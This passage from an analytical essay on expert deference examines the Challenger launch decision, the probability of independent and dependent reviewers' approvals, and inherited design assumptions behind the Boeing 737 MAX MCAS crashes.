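| Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson | Thiokol engineers who knew the seals best |
| Robert Lund | Thiokol's vice president for engineering |
| Joe Kilminster | Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme |
| Jerry Mason | Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah |
| Allan McDonald | Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site |
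| Larry Mulloy | Manager of the boosters at Marshall |
| Stanley Reinartz | Mulloy's superior at Marshall |
| George Hardy | Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering |
| Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore | Senior NASA officials responsible for the launch, who were not on the call |

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. McDonald asked his colleagues in Utah to determine the lowest temperature at which they would recommend flying, and told them this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". If the question was partly about engineering and partly about management, he was asking for slightly too much, but he had good reason to worry about who would answer it.

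Early that evening, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, 34 people at three sites joined a longer call. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He described the jet-black soot from the 53°F flight. Someone pointed out that another flight had leaked soot at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the parts himself and the cold flight was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

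Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy turned to Kilminster, who said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

Mulloy argued that the second ring would seal even if the first was slow. He also asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, though witnesses remembered his words differently. He later explained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. It was fair to question the rule, because a ban on flying colder than before is a policy about risk as well as a finding about rubber. Even McDonald could see why Marshall took issue with the figure of 53°F, but he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he thought was the lowest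 temperature for which anyone had qualified the motor.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line to talk to his colleagues. They took about thirty.

### The management hat

Mason opened the private discussion in Utah by saying that the company had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were getting nowhere. Boisjoly remembered nobody else speaking for or against the launch. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four senior managers settled the matter among themselves, and Lund changed his position.

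Philosophy News' *Engineers, Expertise, and Organizations*, an account of how one teacher presents the case, treats the remark as a conflict between two roles. Engineers answer for public safety, managers answer for the organization, and Lund was both. That is true, but even after Lund switched to the manager's role, he was still answering the engineers' question of whether the seals would work. A management decision would have been something like "our engineers think this danger is serious, and we have decided that the launch is worth it". Instead, Kilminster came back on the line and reported that the first ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that if it did not seal, the second ring would. These are engineering claims, and the two people who knew most about the seals had just disputed them.

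Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts, in which somebody eventually had to make a judgement call. Their view has some merit, because engineers often disagree and the most worried person in the room should not automatically win. Marshall also had some evidence for its position, since a full-sized ring had held in two tests at 30°F, though not in a real joint. But Mason was most persuaded by tests in which rings had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of them. Those tests took place at ordinary temperatures and showed how much damage a ring could survive, whereas Boisjoly feared that a cold ring would not seal in time.

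When Kilminster had finished, Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed. Nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it and sent it by fax.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, with its seals at about 31°F. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right booster, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died.

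### Who had to prove what

NASA's reviews normally placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly. They had to show that the launch was safe, and contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready. Boisjoly testified that on this night it was "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund agreed that the roles had switched and said he noticed only days later.

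Even if everyone on the call had agreed about the seals, the decision could have depended on what Thiokol was required to prove. Suppose they had all accepted that the seals had a one-in-ten chance of failing. Thiokol could then have proved neither that the launch was safe nor that the seals would fail. The shuttle would have stayed on the ground if Thiokol had to prove safety, and flown if it had to prove failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the joints held that morning.

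The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows whether a launch is safe, so assigning it is part of deciding how much risk to accept. Specialists have no special claim to make that choice, but an organization that wants to use their warnings has to make it in advance, or the most forceful person on the call may make it instead.

The same thing happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter. Rockwell was worried that ice on the launch tower might hit the vehicle, and one of its vice presidents told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss, and the director of shuttle engineering at the launch site did not take Rockwell's words as a "no-go". Another Rockwell vice president said afterwards that the company could not prove the launch was safe, as NASA normally asked it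 to do. The commission found that the ice did not cause the accident, but that NASA appeared to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

Rockwell's wording shows a difficulty with asking specialists to stay strictly within their field. Its representatives reported that the risk was unknown and left NASA to decide what to do. De Winter and Kosolosky, in an article on production pressure at NASA, quote a House of Representatives committee that complained that contractors could "express concern" without ever asking NASA to stop. The committee's objection was that contractors could this way avoid delaying a successful flight and still have warned everyone if it failed. A specialist who gives only an estimate should at least make sure somebody else knows they now have to make the decision.

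### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The disagreement was about a probability, so managers could not settle it by appealing to their right to decide which risks to take. Feynman checked the estimates against nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a vehicle with people aboard necessarily had a chance of success very close to 1. Feynman wondered whether they meant that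 the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The 24 earlier flights without a loss were very weak evidence for management's risk figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight. If the risk were 1 in 100, 24 flights in a row would still succeed 79% of the time. If it were 1 in 100,000, they would almost always succeed. By Bayes' rule, the clean record should therefore have shifted the odds towards management's figure by a factor of only about 1.3. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions in total and lost two. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

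But the engineers disagreed with one another. For the shuttle's main engines alone, Feynman reported that engineers at the manufacturer estimated the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. A manager who wanted to defer to the engineers would have had to choose which ones. The lowest of these estimates came from the company that made the engine, probably not by coincidence.

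Feynman also objected to how managers used the engineering term "safety factor", which they had adopted without understanding it. They claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

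### What a better chart could have shown

The managers on the call looked for a link between temperature and damage to the seals between booster segments, but they compared only flights that had damage. Those seven flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, don't make cold look especially dangerous. A pattern appeared when the commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty should be left out because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them.

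If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. This slightly overstates the case, because the commission had seen the data before it divided the flights into warm and cold. The damage had another possible cause. Early in 1984, before any of the cold flights, Thiokol and NASA had raised the air pressure in a leak test, which tended to blow holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from the rings. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights after that change. All four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the eleven warm ones.

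Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a statistical model to the flight record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure of these joints, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. No flight had launched within 20 degrees of 31°F, so the first figure depends heavily on extrapolation. Still, a manager could have weighed a 13% risk against the drawbacks of waiting until the afternoon. Even 2% is uncomfortably close to Feynman's estimate for ordinary rockets.

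According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the statistician Edward Tufte argued that the decision would probably have been different if Thiokol had presented all the O-ring data. On this reading, the experts knew the danger but explained it badly. In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Boisjoly, Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied that the engineers did not have all the temperatures Tufte's chart needed. They also objected that the chart mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures and combined different kinds of damage into one score, when the engineers' real worry was gas blowing past the ring.

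Boisjoly was defending himself, but the reply seems largely right about that evening. The engineers had a few hours to prepare, and Boisjoly said on the call that he had been trying to get more data since October. The reply is less convincing about the year before, because Thiokol had suspected since January 1985 that cold was a problem, and the commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had ever carefully analysed the whole flight record.

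Any of the 34 people on the call could have asked about the missing data from flights with no damage. This was a statistician's question and required no knowledge of rubber. Boisjoly had seen the soot and knew what it meant. Someone from another field could have accepted everything he said about seals and helped him show that the danger grew with the cold.

### Managers against experts, or everyone together

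The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to please a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Other writers blame groupthink, which a later section covers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the records in the National Archives. She found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for making decisions, and that the commission had misunderstood the technical language NASA's managers used to explain themselves. Engineers examined the damage after each flight and tried to fix it, but as the shuttle kept coming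 back, they came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster.

Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. Thiokol had analyzed the soot of January 1985 and called it acceptable. The chart Boisjoly used on the night of the teleconference included his reasons for having continued to fly. In December 1985 McDonald, who would argue hard against the launch a month later, asked NASA to close its file on the erosion problem, although the task force had not solved it. A colleague who had drafted the request told the commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it".

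But not everyone accepted the fault. Engineers at Marshall had objected to the joint in the 1970s, and Boisjoly had predicted deaths. Bob Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who wrote "HELP!", thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals, and admitted that the people he had told were "not the right people". Vaughan's account explains well why a shuttle with a known fault was on the launch pad, but it explains less about the thirty minutes in Utah when the engineers refused to stretch the limit any further and their managers stretched it without their agreement.

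Normalization also makes deference more dangerous, because the word "acceptable" combines different judgements without showing them separately. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the cold flight mentioned temperature. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, it had been reduced to a single page that described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. An official who deferred to that page was accepting an estimate of the risk, a standard for how much risk to take, and several years of habit, with no way to tell them apart.

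### Who should have deferred, and about what

Aldrich and Moore could not have judged the seals themselves, so it was reasonable for them to rely on Marshall and Thiokol about rubber. But it was their job to decide whether the flight as a whole was worth the risk, and nobody told them there was anything to decide. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about rough seas in the booster recovery area and did not mention the O-rings. He considered the seals a matter for his own level, which had already resolved it. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, said that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

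William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard about the argument at five in the morning. Reinartz and Mulloy told him that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch, and they showed him Kilminster's fax. Lucas later said that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He had no reason to redo their analysis, but he knew that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against flying, and he could have asked whether they had changed their minds.

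Boisjoly and Thompson were right not to defer to anyone about the seals. Boisjoly accepted that managers may listen to an engineer and then decide otherwise. That is sensible when the question is how much risk to accept, but it was less sensible here, because his managers were about to tell NASA something about the seals that he believed to be false. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, Boisjoly was one of the few people who could have told Marshall that the engineers had not changed their minds. He had already argued for hours, and contradicting his own company in front of its customer would have taken unusual courage, but his silence left Marshall thinking that he agreed.

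Lund's case is harder. He testified that when Mulloy and Hardy rejected his advice, he wondered what he had missed. A good expert sometimes has that thought, and Mulloy and Hardy were experienced people with engineers of their own. Their opinion might reasonably have made him less sure that the seals would fail, but it could hardly have made him sure that they would hold. Because launching put seven lives at risk and the alternative was a delay, moderate doubt about the seals was enough reason to keep recommending against launch. Lund's mistake was to defer to Marshall about the burden of proof as well as about the joint.

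Hardy disagreed with Thiokol's engineers but refused to launch over their objection. This was a good rule because it kept him from overriding their judgement with his own, but it depended on Thiokol's answer coming from the people who understood the seals. After the break, the answer came from four managers, and Hardy could not hear the discussion in Utah. Mulloy and Reinartz had more warning, because McDonald was with them at the launch site and was still arguing. He told them that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the shuttle fly outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified, and they answered that it was not his concern.

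Marshall's managers took Thiokol's final recommendation as the contractor's expert opinion. But Thiokol's managers had changed their earlier recommendation partly because Marshall's experts disagreed with it. The reasons Kilminster read out closely resembled the ones Mulloy and Hardy had given him an hour earlier.

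## Why approvals count for less when reviewers rely on each other

A second approval is useful to the extent that it is independent of the first, so that one reviewer could be right where the other is wrong. Thiokol's approval of the Challenger launch added much less assurance to Marshall's than it seemed to, because Thiokol's managers had reversed their position partly in deference to Marshall.

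### Four reviewers and one fault

Suppose each of the four reviewers at the rocket company has a 60% chance of catching a certain fault. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. If the other three repeat the first reviewer's verdict, all four miss the fault whenever the first reviewer does, which is 40% of the time.

The company is then paying four reviewers for the work of one, although none of them has become worse at the job. A reviewer who copies a colleague with a 60% success rate also has a 60% success rate, so a manager who checked each reviewer's record separately would find nothing wrong.

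Most reviewers are somewhere in between. Let d be the chance that each of the later three copies the first reviewer instead of judging for herself. Once he has missed the fault, a later reviewer will miss it too if she copies him (probability d) or if she judges for herself and fails (probability 0.4 × (1 − d)). The chance that the fault gets past everyone is therefore:

0.4 × (d + 0.4(1 − d))³

If d is one half, this comes to about 14%. Four reviewers who copy half the time are therefore only slightly better than two who never copy, who would miss 16% of faults. If d is one in ten, the chance of missing the fault is 3.9%, compared with 2.6% when no one copies.

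Copying also changes what the manager should conclude from four "go"s. In the table below, one rocket in ten has the fault, and each reviewer wrongly objects to a sound rocket 10% of the time.

| How often the later reviewers copy | All four miss a fault | At least one objects to a sound rocket | Chance of a fault after four "go"s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.6% | 34% | about 1 in 230 |
| Half the time | 14% | 23% | about 1 in 50 |
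| Always | 40% | 10% | about 1 in 20 |

These figures assume that every reviewer is equally likely to catch the fault, so they do not apply to the leaking fitting. Only the operations lead could have spotted that fault, so it made no difference whether the other three reviewers copied one another.

### The cost of more opinions

The table also shows why a company might not want four independent reviewers. If any one of them can stop a launch, independence raises the rate of false alarms from 10% to 34%.

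Whether independent review is worth the extra holds depends on how common faults are. If 100 of 1,000 rockets were faulty, reviewers who always copy would let 40 faulty rockets fly and hold 90 sound ones. Independent reviewers would let about 3 faulty rockets fly and hold about 310 sound ones, which is roughly six extra holds for each faulty launch they prevent. In the earlier tank example, launching with an unsound tank was about 13 times as bad as a needless hold, so six extra holds would be worthwhile. But if only 10 of 1,000 rockets were faulty, independent reviewers would add about 64 holds for each faulty launch they prevent, which is too many by the same standard.

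However, most of these false alarms come from letting a single objection stop the launch, and the company can change that rule without giving up independence. If it takes two objections to stop a launch, four independent reviewers miss 18% of faults and hold only 5% of sound rockets. Reviewers who always copy miss more faults and hold more sound rockets. A two-objection rule would still have been wrong for the helium tank, because nobody else knew about the fitting, so nobody could have seconded the operations lead. In that case, a single objection should at least have led someone to ask her a question.

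### Juries and copied exam answers

The best-known result about independent opinions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if 100 of the 101 copy the remaining member, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

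The theorem is slightly awkward for a manager to use because, as Dellsén points out, it describes what happens as a group grows while its independence stays the same. A manager with four reviewers needs to know what happens if those four become more or less independent.

Goldman argued that people who merely repeat what another person says add no weight to it, however many of them there are. A second person's agreement adds weight only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong. A reviewer who agrees with the structures engineer 80% of the time, regardless of the state of the tank, adds nothing, even though she sometimes disagrees with him.

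Lackey replies, as Worsnip summarizes it, that real experts are rarely this passive. They check some of one another's work and decide whose views to pass on. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett examines this reply using the example of a logic exam. A student who is stuck on a question looks at three friends' papers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but Chad copied his from Beth. It seems clear that the student has no reason to side with the majority.

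Lackey would ask how Chad copied. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad reads through her answer before copying it, which catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer. If the two still agree, the chance that they are right rises from 83% to 91%. If Chad were as good at logic as Beth and had worked out the answer alone, their agreement would have raised it to 96%. An engineer who reads through a colleague's calculation therefore provides a real check, but a weaker one than an equally good engineer who redoes the calculation.

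Chad might instead have concluded that Beth is good at logic and copied her answer without reading it. Lackey thinks his agreement still counts for something. Barnett replies that the useful information is Chad's good opinion of Beth, which the student could have learned even if Chad had missed the exam. Similarly, a reviewer who says "go" because the structures engineer has a good record gives the manager her opinion of the engineer without adding any evidence about the tank.

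Lackey is probably right about experts in the same field, who can usually follow one another's work well enough to notice some mistakes. Her reply is much weaker when a review spans several fields. The software engineer cannot check the bracket at all, so if her "go" seems to cover it, she is only repeating what her colleague said.

### Dependence without copying

People can also make the same mistake without speaking to one another. Barnett imagines two ways of telling the sex of a chicken, one from how it moves its head and the other from how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies both correctly. One woman uses the first method and says a chicken is female. Millions of people use the second and say it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all rely on the same method and so are either all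 right or all wrong.

Approvals also count for less when the engineers giving them use the same simulation or learned the same rule of thumb from the same teacher. The same is true when departments build on an assumption none of them has tested, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Barnett proposes a test for such reliance that a manager could use before a meeting. A second opinion depends completely on a first if someone who knew the first could predict the second with certainty. If the manager knows that the operations lead will repeat whatever the structures engineer says, there is no point in asking the operations lead as well. But an unpredictable answer isn't necessarily worth more. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but someone who has already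 seen Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six.

### How sensible people follow one another into a mistake

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which each person has good reason to copy those who went before, but the whole group can still be wrong.

A game with two urns shows how this happens. One urn contains two red balls and one blue, and the other contains two blue and one red. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin. Each player in turn draws a ball from that urn in private, puts the ball back, and announces which urn they think was chosen.

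1. The first player draws a red ball and says "the red urn". She has nothing else to go on, so everyone can tell what she drew.
2. The second player also draws red and says the same. If he had drawn blue, the two draws would have cancelled out, and we can assume that he would have gone with his own ball.
3. The third player draws blue. She can infer that the first two drew red, and two reds outweigh one blue, so she says "the red urn" as well.
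4. The fourth player realizes that the third would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her answer. He should follow the first two for the same reason she did, and so should everyone after him.

The group stopped learning after two draws, even though everyone reasoned correctly. With these urns, the first two balls both point to the wrong urn one time in nine and to the right one four times in nine. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, however many people join it. If 101 players had shown one another the balls they drew, the majority colour would have identified the urn more than 99.9% of the time.

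In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), subjects played a game of this kind. Each subject saw a private draw from a hidden urn, heard the earlier predictions, and then publicly predicted which of two urns the draw came from, earning money if they were right. When the early predictions favored one urn strongly enough that later subjects ought to have followed them, cascades usually formed.

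It is less clear that the subjects followed one another for the reasons the theory gives. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested this in another experiment and found little sign that people combined the evidence as the theory requires. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better. This is encouraging for groups because, although a player who sticks with her own ball may be more likely to be wrong, everyone after her learns from her choice what she drew.

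Reviewers may find it harder to do this than players in a laboratory, whose draws are all equally informative. When the acknowledged expert speaks first, a cascade can start at once. In the earlier example, the structures engineer was right about tanks 95% of the time and the operations lead 70%. Suppose that three colleagues, each as reliable as the operations lead and independent of the others, privately suspect a leak. The engineer speaks first and says that the tank is sound. Each colleague weighs her own doubt against his record, works out that he still has an 89% chance of being right, and says "sound". The manager hears four people agree, but if he had heard about all three doubts, he should have put the chance that the tank was sound at only about 60%.

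### Who should speak first

A common remedy for deference is to have people speak in order of increasing expertise, so that junior members cannot just repeat senior ones. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) analyses a committee whose members each have some private information and want to appear well informed. Members may then hide what they know to protect their reputations, as well as because they honestly believe that somebody else knows better.

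In this model, having the least expert member speak first is not always best. A good choice of order helps, but no order brings out everything the members know. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that a committee of more capable experts can make worse decisions, because its members may be more inclined to herd. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a master's thesis, compares speaking orders in a simpler model with two experts who care only about their careers. Having the more expert one speak first generally works better than the reverse, and letting them choose when to speak works better still.

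These are mathematical models, and real reviewers presumably care about the rocket as well as their reputations, so a manager shouldn't rely heavily on any particular order. Collecting everyone's judgement before the discussion avoids the problem of order altogether, as a later section explains.

### What reviewers owe to the people who rely on them

If copying weakens the group without harming the reviewer's own record, the case against it has to rest on its effect on other people. Hazlett makes this case in *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue* with a story in which a villain will free a group of hostages only if they correctly answer a hard true-or-false arithmetic problem. The hostages agree to work separately and to start again if their answers differ. One of them, Elinor, finds maths dull, so she watches lectures on her iPad and copies her neighbour's answer.

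Suppose there are three hostages, each right 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the last. If each hostage works independently, the answer they finally agree on will be wrong about 1.5% of the time. If Elinor copies another hostage's answer instead, it will be wrong about 6% of the time. She is still right 80% of the time, but her copying makes the group about four times as likely to stay locked up.

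Hazlett thinks that voters in a democracy are in much the same position. He calls people who base their votes on other people's votes "epistemic free-riders", a phrase he borrows from Christian List and Philip Pettit. He accepts that the argument doesn't apply to people who are incompetent to judge the question, and that other considerations can outweigh the value of thinking for oneself, which takes time and effort. He also accepts the philosopher David Estlund's point that voters may take advice from someone who does not vote, provided they don't follow it blindly. This last exception is risky for a company, because if all four reviewers take advice from the same outside consultant, his mistake may reach all of them.

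Dellsén's argument about experts in a single field builds on the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's idea that a theory is especially well supported when unconnected kinds of evidence all point to it. Dellsén applies this idea to testimony and offers a proof. He measures a group's dependence by dividing the chance that all its members accept a claim by what that chance would be if they were independent. He then compares two groups whose members are, one for one, equally likely to accept the claim. If the groups are also equally likely to agree on the claim when it is true, agreement in the less dependent group is better evidence for it.

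The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the last condition. People who follow one another agree more often on both true and false claims. Assuming that they are no more likely than others to agree on a true claim means that all of their extra agreement is on false ones. If Dellsén had instead assumed that both groups were equally likely to agree on a false claim, the same algebra would have favoured the more dependent group.

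The example of the four rocket reviewers shows that his conclusion can hold without this assumption. When they switch from never copying to always copying, the chance that they all approve a sound rocket rises from 66% to 90%, but the chance that they all approve a faulty one rises from 2.6% to 40%. Unanimous approval becomes weaker evidence because three of the reviewers give up their separate chance of catching the fault. If all four would have missed the same faults anyway, like the millions who judge chickens by their strut, the manager would have gained nothing from their thinking separately.

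Neither argument implies that everyone should have an opinion about everything. In later work, Dellsén says that thinking for oneself has this value only for people whom others might consult on the question. By that standard, the operations lead owed the manager an opinion on the tank, but the software engineer didn't owe anyone an opinion on the bracket.

### Believing one thing and reporting another

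One objection is that a reviewer who has just heard from a better-informed colleague has new evidence, which it seems irrational to ignore. Zagzebski argues that this holds even between equals. If a person trusts her own judgement because she is able and careful, then to be consistent she must also trust anyone else who is just as able and careful.

The reply that the group would benefit does not help much. Worsnip notes that it depends on epistemic consequentialism, the controversial view that the rational thing to believe depends on the consequences of believing it. Critics of this view hold that only the evidence matters, and they seem to be right about the operations lead. If she talked herself into believing in a leak because the manager needed a range of opinions, she would be deceiving herself.

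Dellsén can accept the objection in full, because his ideal applies to what experts report when they speak as experts, not to what they believe. The operations lead can believe the structures engineer and still report her own assessment, as long as she makes clear which is her assessment and which is a belief she took from the engineer.

Her own assessment is easier for the manager to use correctly than her overall belief. Suppose she weighs the structures engineer's opinion against her own, as she should, and reports her overall belief, an 89% chance that the tank is sound. If the manager takes this for a separate opinion and combines it with the engineer's 95%, he will arrive at more than 99%. He will have counted the engineer's opinion twice, so her doubt will have made him more confident. If she had reported only her own suspicion of a leak, he could have combined it with the engineer's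 opinion himself and reached the right figure of 89%.

The distinction helps Hazlett less, because his argument is about belief itself and people vote according to what they believe. But he asks only that people prefer to work things out for themselves, other things being equal, and looking for more evidence never requires anyone to believe against the evidence they have. Elinor could have been sure that her neighbour was right and still have done the sum. Hazlett adds that experts can supply arguments as well as answers. Someone can ask a biologist whether whales evolved from land mammals, or ask to go through the anatomical evidence. Dellsén similarly objects only to taking a colleague's word for something. If a reviewer thinks through the structures engineer's explanation for herself and is persuaded, she keeps her independence in his sense, although she and the engineer may still share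 a mistake.

In practice, the two can be hard to keep apart. Once the engineer has explained how gas loses pressure in the cold, the operations lead may no longer be able to say how worried she was before he spoke. She also has to answer "go" or "no go", and neither answer can express both what she believes and what her crew saw. If she says "no go" because of the fitting alone, she may stop a launch that she thinks is probably safe, and if she says "go", the manager will not hear about the fitting unless he asks.

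## Assumptions passed between departments: the Boeing 737 MAX

A reviewer who repeats a colleague's verdict usually knows she is doing it. People in large companies also rely on colleagues without noticing, when they treat a figure or description from another department as fact.

An inherited assumption is a premise that one department takes from another and builds on without testing it. Suppose the structures engineer at the rocket company tells the software engineer that the rocket will never sway more than two degrees. She writes steering software for that limit and tests it thoroughly. Six months later he makes a tank lighter, and the rocket now sways up to three degrees. He confirms that the new tank is strong enough, and she doesn't retest her software because she hasn't changed it. The rocket may crash even though both engineers checked their own work properly.

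Ordinary review tends to miss such errors because each department checks its own work but accepts what it receives from others. The person who supplied a figure may not know who is using it, and the person using it may be unable to judge it or unaware of the conditions attached to it.

Assumptions of this kind contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

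### A small system that grew

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail how MCAS came about. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737, a 1967 design, sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up.

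The engines' new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when the wings are tilted steeply against the oncoming air. In one high-speed test turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the US regulator, the FAA, requires a smooth force. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, then turned to software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

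The first version of MCAS acted only at high speed and in turns much harder than airline passengers normally experience. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. But test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees.

The MAX has two sensors that measure angle of attack, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a more cautious version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the tail only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off just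 by pulling back on the column.

The FAA's rules made the sensors easy to overlook. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the aircraft's certification. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the rules cover the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect. The sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside the certification review, even though they could strongly affect MCAS. The specialists recommended that reviews also cover any part that affects a change.

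### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within about four seconds. That figure came from FAA guidance on test flights. A test pilot who triggers a fault on purpose knows what is coming, so under the guidance he waits before responding, typically one second to recognize the fault and three to react. The joint review observed that manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that airline pilots will respond correctly in four seconds.

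The reviewers found no studies to support the three-second figure. It dates back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. FAA studies have found that non-airline pilots can take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found response times much longer than the guidance gives, even when the pilots expected the event.

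The redesign made the four-second assumption much more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The original version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in about two seconds, so a slow pilot would have faced no more movement from one activation than a quick one. The new version could keep going for about nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees, more than twice what Boeing had assumed.

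The assumption also helped to justify the single sensor. Manufacturers rate each possible fault as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating requires stronger safeguards. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would notice the movement and deal with it promptly. With that rating, MCAS did not need a second sensor.

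Boeing rated the same fault "hazardous" if it occurred during a more extreme manoeuvre, so its probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. To meet that standard, Boeing multiplied the probability of the fault by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre at the time, which allowed the fault itself to be as likely as 1 in 10,000. The joint review called this approach non-standard. It also makes sense only if the fault is fairly harmless during the rest of the flight, which again depended on pilots responding quickly.

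### What the simulators showed

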